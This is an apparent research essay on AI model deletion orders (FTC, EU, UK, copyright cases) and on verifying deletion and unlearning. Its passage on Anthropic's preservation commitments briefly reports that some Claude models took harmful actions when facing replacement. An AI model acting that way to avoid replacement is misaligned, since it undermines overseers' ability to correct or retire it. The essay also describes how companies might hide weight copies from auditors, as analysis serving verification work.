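The FTC's first order of this kind, in December 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The order covered algorithms and equations that came even partly from those data. But the company had become insolvent the year before and did not answer the FTC's complaint, so the order had little practical effect.

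In the same year, the FTC let much larger companies keep their technology. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, points to two settlements that commissioners approved by three votes to two. One let Google and YouTube keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data about children, and the other let Facebook keep its face-recognition technology. Chopra welcomed the Everalbum order as "an important course correction".

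Everalbum was the first company with a working AI business that the FTC ordered to delete models, and other companies later faced such orders. The FTC had already used model deletion against Cambridge Analytica, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) overlooked when it described the deletion in the Everalbum case as a powerful tool that the FTC had not used before.

| Company and year | What the company did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy besides the data |
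|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users to obtain their data for political profiling | Algorithms and equations that came from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and deletion | Models and algorithms developed with the users' biometric information |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from the data |
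| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent and used them for advertising | Models and algorithms developed with the data |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff watch customers' private videos, and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from the videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Algorithms and other products developed with the shoppers' images |
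| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data that its privacy software had collected | Products and algorithms that its subsidiary Jumpshot had derived from the data |

Several of these companies had little to lose by complying. Edmodo had closed its American service before the order, Avast had shut Jumpshot in 2020, and Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition that year. None of the seven orders concerned a large language model. The orders are therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if it had to destroy a model that earned most of its revenue.

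The Rite Aid order went further than most because the company also had to direct third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. This matters when a company has shared its data or models. But the direction is only a request if the order doesn't bind the third party, and the FTC would again have to rely on what it was told.

### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

Everalbum ran a free photo app, Ever, and its Paravision business sold face-recognition technology to clients in security and air travel. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over face recognition, and that it had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them.

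The FTC's order set out separate duties for the photos, the numbers that Everalbum had calculated from them, and the models:

- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to their creation. A face embedding is a list of numbers that represents a face.
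- Within the same 90 days, it had to delete any "Affected Work Product".

Each duty required its own sworn statement to the FTC. The final order is dated May 7, 2021, so the deadline for the models was August 5.

The term "Affected Work Product" covers every model or algorithm that Everalbum developed, even "in part", with biometric information from the app's users. The definition sets no minimum, so Everalbum would have to delete a model trained on ten million photos even if only one came from an Ever user. The duty applies whether or not the user consented, although consent does matter for the face embeddings. Chopra described the duty more narrowly in his statement, as deleting technologies that the company had enhanced with "improperly obtained photos".

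A test based on origin is convenient for a regulator because nobody has to measure how much the photos influenced the model. The regulator should be able to tell from the company's training records whether it used them. The test is harder to apply to derived models. If Everalbum had trained an affected model further on new photos, the result would almost certainly count as developed "in part" with the Ever photos, since training started from the old weights. But if it had used the old model to label new photos and trained a new model on those labels, the new model would have learned from the old one without ever processing an Ever photo. The order doesn't mention distillation, checkpoints or backups, so a company and the FTC could disagree about whether it covers them.

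Copies held by customers are another gap in the order. It binds the company, its successors, its staff and agents, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who has notice of it. A customer who had already bought the software and only kept using it might not fit that description. The deletion clause also doesn't require the company to list its customers or recall old versions.

The order also let Everalbum keep material it would otherwise have had to delete, if a government agency requested it or a law, court order or other legal obligation required it, including rules on preserving evidence for pending litigation. Everalbum had to describe in its sworn statement what it was keeping and name the agency or obligation responsible. Once the obligation ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so.

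For ten years, the company must create records that demonstrate full compliance, and it must keep each one for five years. The order lasts at least 20 years. The company could therefore lawfully destroy a record from the August 2021 deadline as early as August 2026, about 15 years before the order expires. An auditor who arrived later might not find the best evidence of the deletion.

The FTC did give itself ways to check. It can demand further sworn reports and records, which the company must provide within ten days, and it can interview staff who agree to talk. Its investigators can pose as customers or suppliers without warning, and it keeps its general legal powers to compel evidence. An investigator posing as a customer might discover that the company was still selling an old model, but probably wouldn't learn of a copy it kept and didn't use.

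These are powers to investigate, and the order doesn't require the FTC to use them or the company to hire an outside auditor to confirm the deletion. The FTC has required outside checks in other orders, such as periodic independent assessments of Ring's privacy and security programme. A similar clause for deletion would have been a modest addition to this order.

### What Paravision reported

Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021. A year after the order, the company had to describe in detail how it had complied with each part. Its chief executive signed the compliance report under penalty of perjury on May 5, 2022. The report is ten pages long without its exhibit, and much of that is the text of the order, which the company repeats before responding to it.

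In its one-sentence response on deletion, the company wrote that it had "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data", and cited the three deletion clauses. The sentence refers only to "data", although one of those clauses covers models. The report doesn't give the number of models, describe how the company found and erased them, or state whether it kept anything under the exception for legal obligations.

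The earlier sworn statements may contain those details, but the company did not attach the statements to the report. It did attach more than 30 signed acknowledgments from people who had received a copy of the order.

In the report, Paravision stated that it had trained the products it was selling only on public datasets, images from consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. Those suppliers were contractually required to obtain consent. The company had shut down Ever in September 2020, months before the order. It evidently stayed in business after losing the older models, and it described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world.

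A false statement would have exposed the person who signed it to prosecution for perjury, and the company to civil penalties for violating the order. This threat deters lying, particularly by executives who would gain little personally from keeping an old model, and gives them a reason to check with their engineers before signing. But it deters lying only to the extent that somebody might discover the lie. And an executive who sincerely believes that every copy is gone can swear to it without committing perjury, even if a forgotten backup survives.

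The public record contains only Paravision's statement that it had previously given the FTC assurances. The FTC may have asked for more in private. Neither the order nor the report describes an independent technical check of the company's storage, so they can't establish that the models are gone. There is no evidence that Paravision lied, and it had less reason to lie because it had a replacement for the models.

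### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

The 2026 OkCupid case produced even less formal evidence. In 2014, Clarifai's founder asked OkCupid for photos to train face-recognition models. According to Reuters, some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos, along with location and other information, without contractual limits on their use. It also alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match took extensive steps to conceal the transfer.

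The FTC opened its investigation of OkCupid after a newspaper report in 2019 and settled in March 2026. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) identifies this as the agency's first privacy case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, since Andrew Ferguson became chair in January 2025. Unlike many earlier privacy orders, the settlement did not require a continuing compliance programme.

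The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) did not require anyone to delete anything. It forbids OkCupid and Match to misrepresent their privacy practices, and requires compliance reports and records. The FTC can also question the two companies under oath and demand documents from them. But Clarifai, which had the photos and the models, is not a party to the order.

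According to Reuters, Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, but it reported deleting the models to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a critic of the settlement, on April 16. It also told her office that it had not shared the data with third parties. If Clarifai's account is accurate, the models were deleted, but the FTC had not ordered it. No FTC order bound the company, so a false statement to Trahan's office would not have violated one.

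Clarifai also had about 12 years to use the photos. It did not answer when Reuters asked how long the models had been in use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive through licensing or in derived models. Clarifai's assurance that it had not shared the data doesn't settle this, because a company can license a model without sharing the photos it was trained on.

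The two cases suggest that the strength of the proof depends heavily on how the regulator writes the order. Paravision's order set a deadline, defined which models it covered and required the company to swear that it had destroyed them. In the OkCupid case, the FTC set none of these requirements and had no order against the company in which to set them.

### What European regulators can order

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a regulator that wants a model erased has to consider whether the model contains personal data and whether the company broke the law in training it. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. If that were right, a person's right to erasure would not apply to the model itself.

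The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected such a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. In the board's view, regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must meet two conditions, taking into account all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use:

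- The likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant.

The company has to provide evidence for its claim. The EDPB suggests that regulators examine how the company chose and cleaned its training data, whether its training methods reduce the risk of identifying people, and what it did to limit personal data in the outputs. It also suggests that they review any internal or external audits and tests against known attacks. Those attacks include membership inference, which tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data, and attempts to make the model reproduce or reconstruct its training data. If the regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the company took effective measures,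 it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

This puts the burden of proof on the company, as the Everalbum order does, but requires far more than a signature. Unlike a deletion audit, the tests address only what somebody could get out of one model, so a company could satisfy a regulator on that point while an older checkpoint remained on another server.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators can fine it, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, depending on the facts and on whether the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they can consider whether the company could remedy the violation another way, for example by retraining.

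Suppose a company trained a model on ten million photos and had no right to use 1,000 of them. Under a clause like the one in the Everalbum order, the company would have to destroy the model. A European regulator following the EDPB's opinion would first consider whether the company could remove those 1,000 photos and retrain. If retraining was affordable, an order to destroy the model and everything developed from it would be hard to justify. If the company couldn't tell which photos were unlawful, an order to erase the whole dataset and the model would look more reasonable.

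The opinion also says that a company may be able to keep using a model it trained on unlawfully processed personal data if it makes the model truly anonymous. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model's operation, and the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect its later use. The FTC's definition would still cover this model, because the company developed it "in part" with the data. The American approach is therefore better at taking away the benefit of a violation, but it can require companies to delete models that the European approach would let them keep because they no longer pose a privacy risk.

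Article 58 of the GDPR lets regulators check compliance by auditing a company's data protection, ordering it to provide information, and obtaining access to all the personal data and information they need. Subject to procedural law, they can also enter the premises of the company and of firms that process data on its behalf, and access their equipment. That could include a cloud provider's data centre. Regulators can order the erasure of personal data and ban further processing. A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

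These powers suit a deletion audit better than those in the AI Act, because a regulator can use them to enforce an erasure under privacy law. In principle, they would let a public body search for surviving copies without the company's invitation. But the regulator would still need staff who knew where to look, and the EDPB's opinion includes no procedure for verifying that a company has erased every copy of a model.

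### The UK's ten commitments

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has mostly tried persuasion. On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO wants developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what they do with it, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

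The published examples are modest. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of model development. Apple agreed to add details of its purposes, safety measures and data filters to its privacy documents. These changes may help people find out whether a company holds their data, but they don't help anyone check that a model has stopped using it.

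DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO set out its position on whether models may contain personal data. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government. This difficulty may be why the announced changes focus on transparency, people's rights and safeguards, and do not include destroying models.

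The ICO is monitoring the ten companies' progress. It has separately opened formal investigations into X's Irish company and X.AI over personal data and Grok, including Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images. Poireault quotes the ICO's warning that it "will intervene" where organisations expose people to avoidable harm. These investigations could lead to stronger measures than the commitments, but the ICO has not announced an order to delete a Grok model.

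### Files or models in copyright cases

US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies under copyright law. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked for the destruction of models containing its articles. The best-known settlement so far led to the deletion of files but not models.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files and the copies it had made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy any model. In June of that year, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not, so the authors' strongest claim was about the files. An audit of this deletion would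 search for copies of the books, and Anthropic could pass it without changing its models.

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether a model can itself be an infringing copy. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty Images' photos. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was a form of reproduction, and it granted an injunction to GEMA, the German music-rights society. The London court's reasoning leaves no infringing copy in the model to destroy, while the Munich court's might require a company to change or retrain its model. An auditor would then have to test what the model has memorised.

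### Orders to delete and duties to preserve

A model that a regulator wants deleted may also be evidence in a separate lawsuit. If a photographer sues over a model trained on stolen photos, deleting the model could prevent the photographer from showing what it had memorised. A company might therefore welcome a quick deletion order from a privacy regulator.

OpenAI faced a related conflict in May 2025, when a US magistrate judge in the New York Times case ordered it to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. The plaintiffs wanted the logs as evidence, but OpenAI objected that keeping them undermined its privacy promises. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. A court could similarly order a company to preserve a model.

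Similarly, the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where somebody needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. Such exceptions are necessary, but they complicate an audit. If an auditor finds a copy of the weights after the deadline, the company may have broken the order or may be obeying a court. The Everalbum order sensibly requires the company to list what it keeps and why, but it lets the company store the material itself and does not require it to encrypt the material or hand it to a custodian. Litigation can last for years, and the company would have a working copy throughout.

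A better order would put the preserved weights with the court or an independent custodian, forbid any other use, and set a new deadline for destroying them when the case ends. It would also have to cover copies that the litigants' experts made.

### Is destroying a model a good remedy?

Chopra argues that the models should be destroyed because wrongdoers should forfeit "the fruits" of their deception. Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep the models it had used them to build. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, also considered the model-deletion clause an important part of the settlement.

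The argument for destroying the model is especially strong when the regulator can't impose a fine. The FTC often can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and it couldn't fine Everalbum or OkCupid. In April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use one of its main court powers to recover money for consumers. Without an order to destroy the model, a company might give up only data it no longer needed.

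The main objection is that destroying a model can be far out of proportion to the violation. A large model may rest on data from millions of people, nearly all of it lawfully obtained, and other businesses may have built products on it. An order that covers any model developed "in part" with unlawfully obtained data would harm those businesses even though they had no part in the violation. A developer of a foundation model would also lose far more than Everalbum did.

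But the breadth of the remedy is also what makes it a deterrent. Imagine a model that would be worth $15 million without some unlawful data and $20 million with it, so that breaking the law gains the company $5 million. If the company has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, and would then lose only the $5 million gain, its expected loss is $1.25 million and breaking the law still pays. If it would lose the whole model, its expected loss is

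¼ × $20 million = $5 million,

which just cancels the gain. If the company also had an even chance of secretly keeping a usable copy, the expected loss would fall to $2.5 million, and breaking the law would pay again. The example leaves out fines and any income before the order, but it shows why a threat to destroy models loses much of its force if regulators can't verify the destruction.

Deletion orders also have less effect when they come late, because models go out of date quickly and a company with several years' warning can train a replacement before the order arrives. Paravision had a replacement, and Clarifai had more than a decade to train one. A company would lose much more if the regulator acted while the model was still valuable, although it would then also have the strongest reason to hide a copy.

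A strict rule may also reward bad record-keeping. If any trace of unlawful data means a model must be deleted, a developer might prefer not to know which data went into it. Regulators could counter this by presuming that the rule covers a model unless the company shows otherwise, much as the EDPB expects companies to document a claim of anonymity.

The EDPB's proportionality test seems the better starting point for large models, because it allows retraining where that would remove the unlawful data's influence. Regulators should still be able to order a model destroyed if the company built it mainly on unlawful data or can't separate that data from the rest. The FTC's remedy was reasonable for a company like Everalbum, which allegedly used a consumer app to collect faces for a different business. But the proof the FTC accepted would be too weak for a company with a stronger motive to cheat.

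## How could anyone show that a whole model has been destroyed?

A company that wants to keep a model it has agreed to destroy needs only one copy of the weights, and a copy takes up little space:

size = number of weights × bytes per weight.

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. Developers often compress weights to four bits (half a byte), usually with some loss of quality, which reduces the same model to half a terabyte. Either version fits on a single drive. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre. At that speed, someone could copy the full model out of the data centre in 160 seconds and the compressed one in 40.

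### Retired models still exist

When a company retires a model, it stops offering the model to users but may keep the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, on January 5, 2026.

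Anthropic wants to be able to bring old models back. It notes that researchers can still learn from them and that some users are attached to them. In tests, some Claude models also took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

Someone who has lost access to a model can't tell whether the company has retired it or destroyed it. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights and calls this a "low-cost first step", so expense is unlikely to stop another company from secretly keeping a model's weights. Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention deletion orders, though a binding order would presumably override it. A company that preserves its models deliberately should at least know where they are, which would help an auditor.

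### Counting the copies

Suppose a company saved 50 checkpoints of two terabytes each during training and backed up each one in two separate locations. It would have 150 files, totaling 300 terabytes, before anyone adapted the model or sent it to a customer. An auditor would have to account for all of these files and for copies in several other places.

| Where copies may be | What an auditor could ask for | What could still escape |
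|---|---|---|
| Live servers | A list of machines running the model; an inspection | A server missing from the list |
| Checkpoints | Training logs that record each save | A checkpoint that someone saved outside the usual system |
| Backups | Backup catalogues and schedules | A disconnected drive or tape |
| Cloud providers and customers | Contracts, transfer records and confirmation from each recipient | The recipient's own backups |
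| Staff | Download logs, devices and interviews | A personal drive |
| Derived models | Records of how the company made each later model | A student model that shares no weights with the original |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can show that the model has been destroyed. Nobody has a complete list of who downloaded them, and those people may have passed them on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that people can strip out or forge the data about where such a model came from. A regulator can still order the developer to take down the files, erase its own copies and stop selling the model. An auditor could check those steps, but should not certify that the model is gone. A leak or theft of the weights also makes it impossible to show that the model has been destroyed.

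### Statements, logs and erased drives

A sworn statement of the kind the FTC accepted from Everalbum is the weakest evidence. It is more useful if it lists every copy with its location and deletion date, because an investigator can then look for copies missing from the list.

Storage and access logs are better because they can show when someone created, copied or erased a file. They are also good for finding honest mistakes, such as a forgotten backup. But logs expire, administrators may be able to edit them, and each one covers only the system that produced it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its proposed method for removing training data from language models. The method can show that the data are gone from one store, but not from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies.

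An auditor could also search the company's storage for files whose hash matches the model's. This would find exact copies but miss any that were compressed, encrypted, or different by even a single weight.

Deleting a file may leave its contents recoverable, so organisations follow standards for erasing the drive itself. The main American standard is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current revision dates from September 2025 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). It describes three methods. Clearing a drive protects the data against ordinary recovery attempts, purging it should also protect against laboratory techniques, and destroying it also makes the drive unusable. According to NIST's release notice, the revision leaves most technical details to other standards and concentrates on how an organisation should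 run its erasure programme.

The standard is useful once an auditor knows which drives to erase. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard assumed that an organisation could correctly identify where its information was, and warned that one that couldn't would probably lose control of some of its drives. The draft included a sample certificate of sanitisation. If a company completed one for each of 150 drives, the certificates would be good evidence about those drives, but a deletion auditor mainly worries that the model is also on a drive without a certificate.

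### Destroying the key

If a company has always stored its weights in encrypted form, it can make them unreadable by destroying the encryption key. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It is quick and, unlike the methods above, it works on every copy encrypted with that key, including backups the auditor doesn't know about.

The key is far easier to copy than the model. A common type of key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, which someone could write on a slip of paper. An auditor therefore needs evidence about how the company handled the key from the beginning. The evidence is strongest if a tamper-resistant device generated the key, never released it and then erased it under observation. According to NIST, the 2025 revision added guidance on erasing keys and on when an organisation can rely on keys that someone else manages.

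The weights must also be decrypted for a chip to use them, unless the chip keeps its memory encrypted. Anyone with enough access to the running system could save an unencrypted copy, and destroying the key later wouldn't affect that copy. OpenAI said it had encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Destroying the key would amount to deleting the model, provided no unencrypted copy or spare key existed.

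### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure lets an auditor test whether a device is empty without trusting the software on it. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced the idea in 2010 for small devices such as wireless sensors. They wanted to remove malicious software, but the same procedure would remove weights:

1. The auditor finds out exactly how much writable memory the device has and generates that much random data.
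2. The auditor sends the data, and the device writes it over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends all the data back.
4. The auditor compares the two versions. If they match, the device had no room left for anything else.

The method works because nobody can reliably compress random data. If the device secretly kept *b* bits of its old contents, it would have to guess *b* bits of the random data, and its chance of guessing them all would be

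1 / 2^*b*.

For 20 hidden bits, that is already less than one in a million. Half a terabyte of weights is four trillion bits.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device replies with a short code. It calculates the code from the random data using a secret key. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device has to store everything else first. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could calculate it as the data came in and throw the data away. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the code took another 28 to 95 seconds.

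A data centre is a much bigger job. Filling 100 petabytes of storage through one 100-gigabit link would take about 93 days, although a company could use many links at once. The company would first have to move everything else off the drives, which would give it a good opportunity to hide a copy of the model.

Researchers have since found ways to send less data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes one method in which the auditor sends a short random number and the device uses it to calculate enough data to fill its memory. But doubling the memory quadruples the calculation time, and a faster method guarantees the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three real devices, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. A two-terabyte drive is about 4.5 million times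 as big.

The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the device's true capacity, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a simple sensor but difficult to guarantee in a data centre. Solid-state drives, for example, usually keep some spare capacity to replace worn-out cells. An eight-terabyte drive with 7% extra would have 560 spare gigabytes, enough to store the compressed model if someone had altered the drive to use them.

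*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes protocols that remain secure even if another device tries to help the audited one cheat. The auditor times the device's answers to a series of challenges, so the device has too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. Gil-Pons and colleagues give the example of a device with eight kilobytes of memory, for which 71 timed rounds are enough to check that it has erased 90% of its memory, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance that a cheating device passes.

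Even a perfect proof covers only the devices the auditor tests. An employee could copy the weights to a portable drive before the company proves that every server on its list is empty. The proofs would be valid, but the company could later reload the model from the drive. Timing the servers' answers wouldn't prevent this, because the servers wouldn't need the drive during the test.

### Records kept before any order

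An auditor who arrives after a deletion order has to work out where the copies went. This would be much easier if the company had kept a custody record from the start of training, with an entry for every copy it made. Each entry would give the file's hash, its location, who made it and which file it came from, and a later entry would record its deletion. The company could regularly send a hash of the whole record to an outside body, so that any later change to old entries could be detected. After an order, the auditor would look for copies with no recorded deletion and test whether anyone could have made a copy without creating an entry.

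Parts of such a system exist. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records signed hashes of the dataset and the finished model during training, so an outsider can later check whether a file matches the record. The prototype handles only fairly simple models for tables and images. It also signs everything with a single key, so whoever controls that key could forge a record.

Most of the work on stronger records concerns agreements to limit AI training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a declared run, in part by repeating some of the training. Governments would also track chip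 sales so that nobody could build a secret supply. Cryptographic proofs about training rely on similar records.

This would give a deletion auditor a list of training runs that a company couldn't easily shorten. It would also create more copies to delete, because the snapshots and the transcripts contain weights. A deletion order would have to cover both, and the auditor could keep only the hashes.

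But Shavit warns that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. A hidden copy is therefore much harder to detect than a hidden training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. They propose six methods: security features in chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

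Their methods are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. But a single server with eight chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could run the compressed trillion-weight model. Monitoring might therefore catch a company that was still serving a supposedly destroyed model to millions of customers, but would probably miss one that used it quietly to label data for a new model.

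Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so regulators could use them soon. Baker and colleagues caution that the success of these methods depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They are therefore less promising for checking deletion than for detecting secret training, because one person can keep a secret copy of a model, whereas training one in secret takes a large team.

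Restricting where the weights can go in the first place would help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the data centre closely. They also argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready yet. Most researchers seem to agree that inspectors are necessary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include inspections at short notice.

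Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would record a hash of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick any hash and require the company to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. Each random check raises the chance of catching a false record.

If the company sent out two petabytes of data in records of equal size, and two terabytes of it was a secret copy of the model, the copy would make up 0.1% of the records, and 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding part of it. The company would have to store all the traffic for as long as the auditor might ask for it, which could be expensive. The design also relies on somebody else to watch the building, so it wouldn't detect an employee leaving with a drive.

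None of these systems can show what copies were made before it was installed. Regulators should therefore require large developers to start keeping custody records before any dispute begins. Developers already have good reason to track their weights, if only to protect them from theft.

### Where should an order stop?

A destruction order should cover every model that started from the deleted weights, much as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would by default. Otherwise a company could train the model a little further and call the result a new one.

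Distillation is a harder case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research on how a developer could avoid a rule that applies only to large models. The developer trains a large model, never releases it, and distils it into a smaller model below the threshold. A company that expected a deletion order could also distil its model, then destroy the original and keep the smaller one.

The order can't cover every model that has learned anything from the deleted one, though. Chatbots' answers are widespread on the web, and other developers may have trained on them without knowing. The order could reasonably include students that the company deliberately trained on a substantial amount of the model's output, and leave out models whose developers used such text unknowingly. The regulator could give customers who adapted the deleted model time to switch to another, since they probably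 did nothing wrong.

### Can a test show that one model descends from another?

If a company claims that its new model was not derived from the one it destroyed, an auditor can sometimes check by comparing the two models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to test whether two models started from separate random weights.

Their method uses the fact that many of a neural network's internal units are interchangeable. Someone could reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, and the model would give the same outputs. Two models that started separately have no reason to have similar units in the same positions. A model adapted from another usually keeps the original order. The basic test works as follows:

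1. Measure how closely the weights of the two models match.
2. Randomly reorder the units of one model and measure the match again.
3. Repeat this *T* times and count how many reordered versions, *m*, match at least as well as the original.
4. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a match this good if the models are unrelated:

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *T*).

If the original order beats all 99 random orders, *p* is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also developed faster tests that can give much smaller *p*-values. They compared 21 openly available models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

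A dishonest company could defeat the basic test by reordering the model's units. A second test prevents this by first matching the corresponding units in the two models. It also works on models with different designs, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. This test has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with it being reliable.

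A company could pass these tests with a new model distilled from the deleted one, because Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. The tests also can't distinguish a model built from the deleted one from a model that only shares its base model. If the company built both the deleted model and the new one from the same lawful base model, a positive result wouldn't show that it had broken the deletion order.

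Another practical problem is that the auditor needs the deleted model's weights for the comparison. A custodian might be able to keep only one layer, since some of the tests work on individual layers and nobody can run a model from a single layer. However, Zhu and colleagues did not study this use, and a company might replace the layer if it knew which one the custodian held.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect model is related to a deleted one without keeping the deleted model's weights. Language models tend to memorize text better when it appears later in training. If how well the suspect model has memorized a set of documents follows the order in which the deleted model was trained on them, the two are probably related. The tester needs that order and can work from the suspect model's outputs, though some versions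 of the test need a great deal of text and others require training new models for comparison. The order of part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, can be enough. A regulator could therefore keep a list of lawful documents in their training order and use it years later to test a suspicious model, without keeping the deleted model or the unlawful data.

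## What must be true for a model to have unlearned data?

To check a claim of unlearning, an auditor first needs to know what the unlearned model should be like. The usual standard is exact retraining, which means training a new model from scratch without the data, but the comparison between the two models needs a more precise definition.

### Exact unlearning

Training involves chance. A developer starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, and chips working in parallel may finish in a different order each time. Two training runs on the same data therefore usually produce different models, so there is no single correct model for the unlearned one to match. Instead, a training method defines a probability distribution over the models it might produce.

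Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, defined deletion as matching that distribution. Suppose method *A* trains a model on dataset *D*, and method *U* then removes the forget set *F*. Unlearning is exact if, for every dataset and forget set,

*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*).

For example, suppose 30% of retraining runs without the forget set would produce a model that approves a certain loan. Then 30% of runs that train on all the data and unlearn the forget set must also produce a model that approves it.

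But the company delivers only one model. An auditor can't tell from one model how often the method would have produced it, just as you can't tell from one roll whether a die is fair.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ slightly. For any property a model might have,

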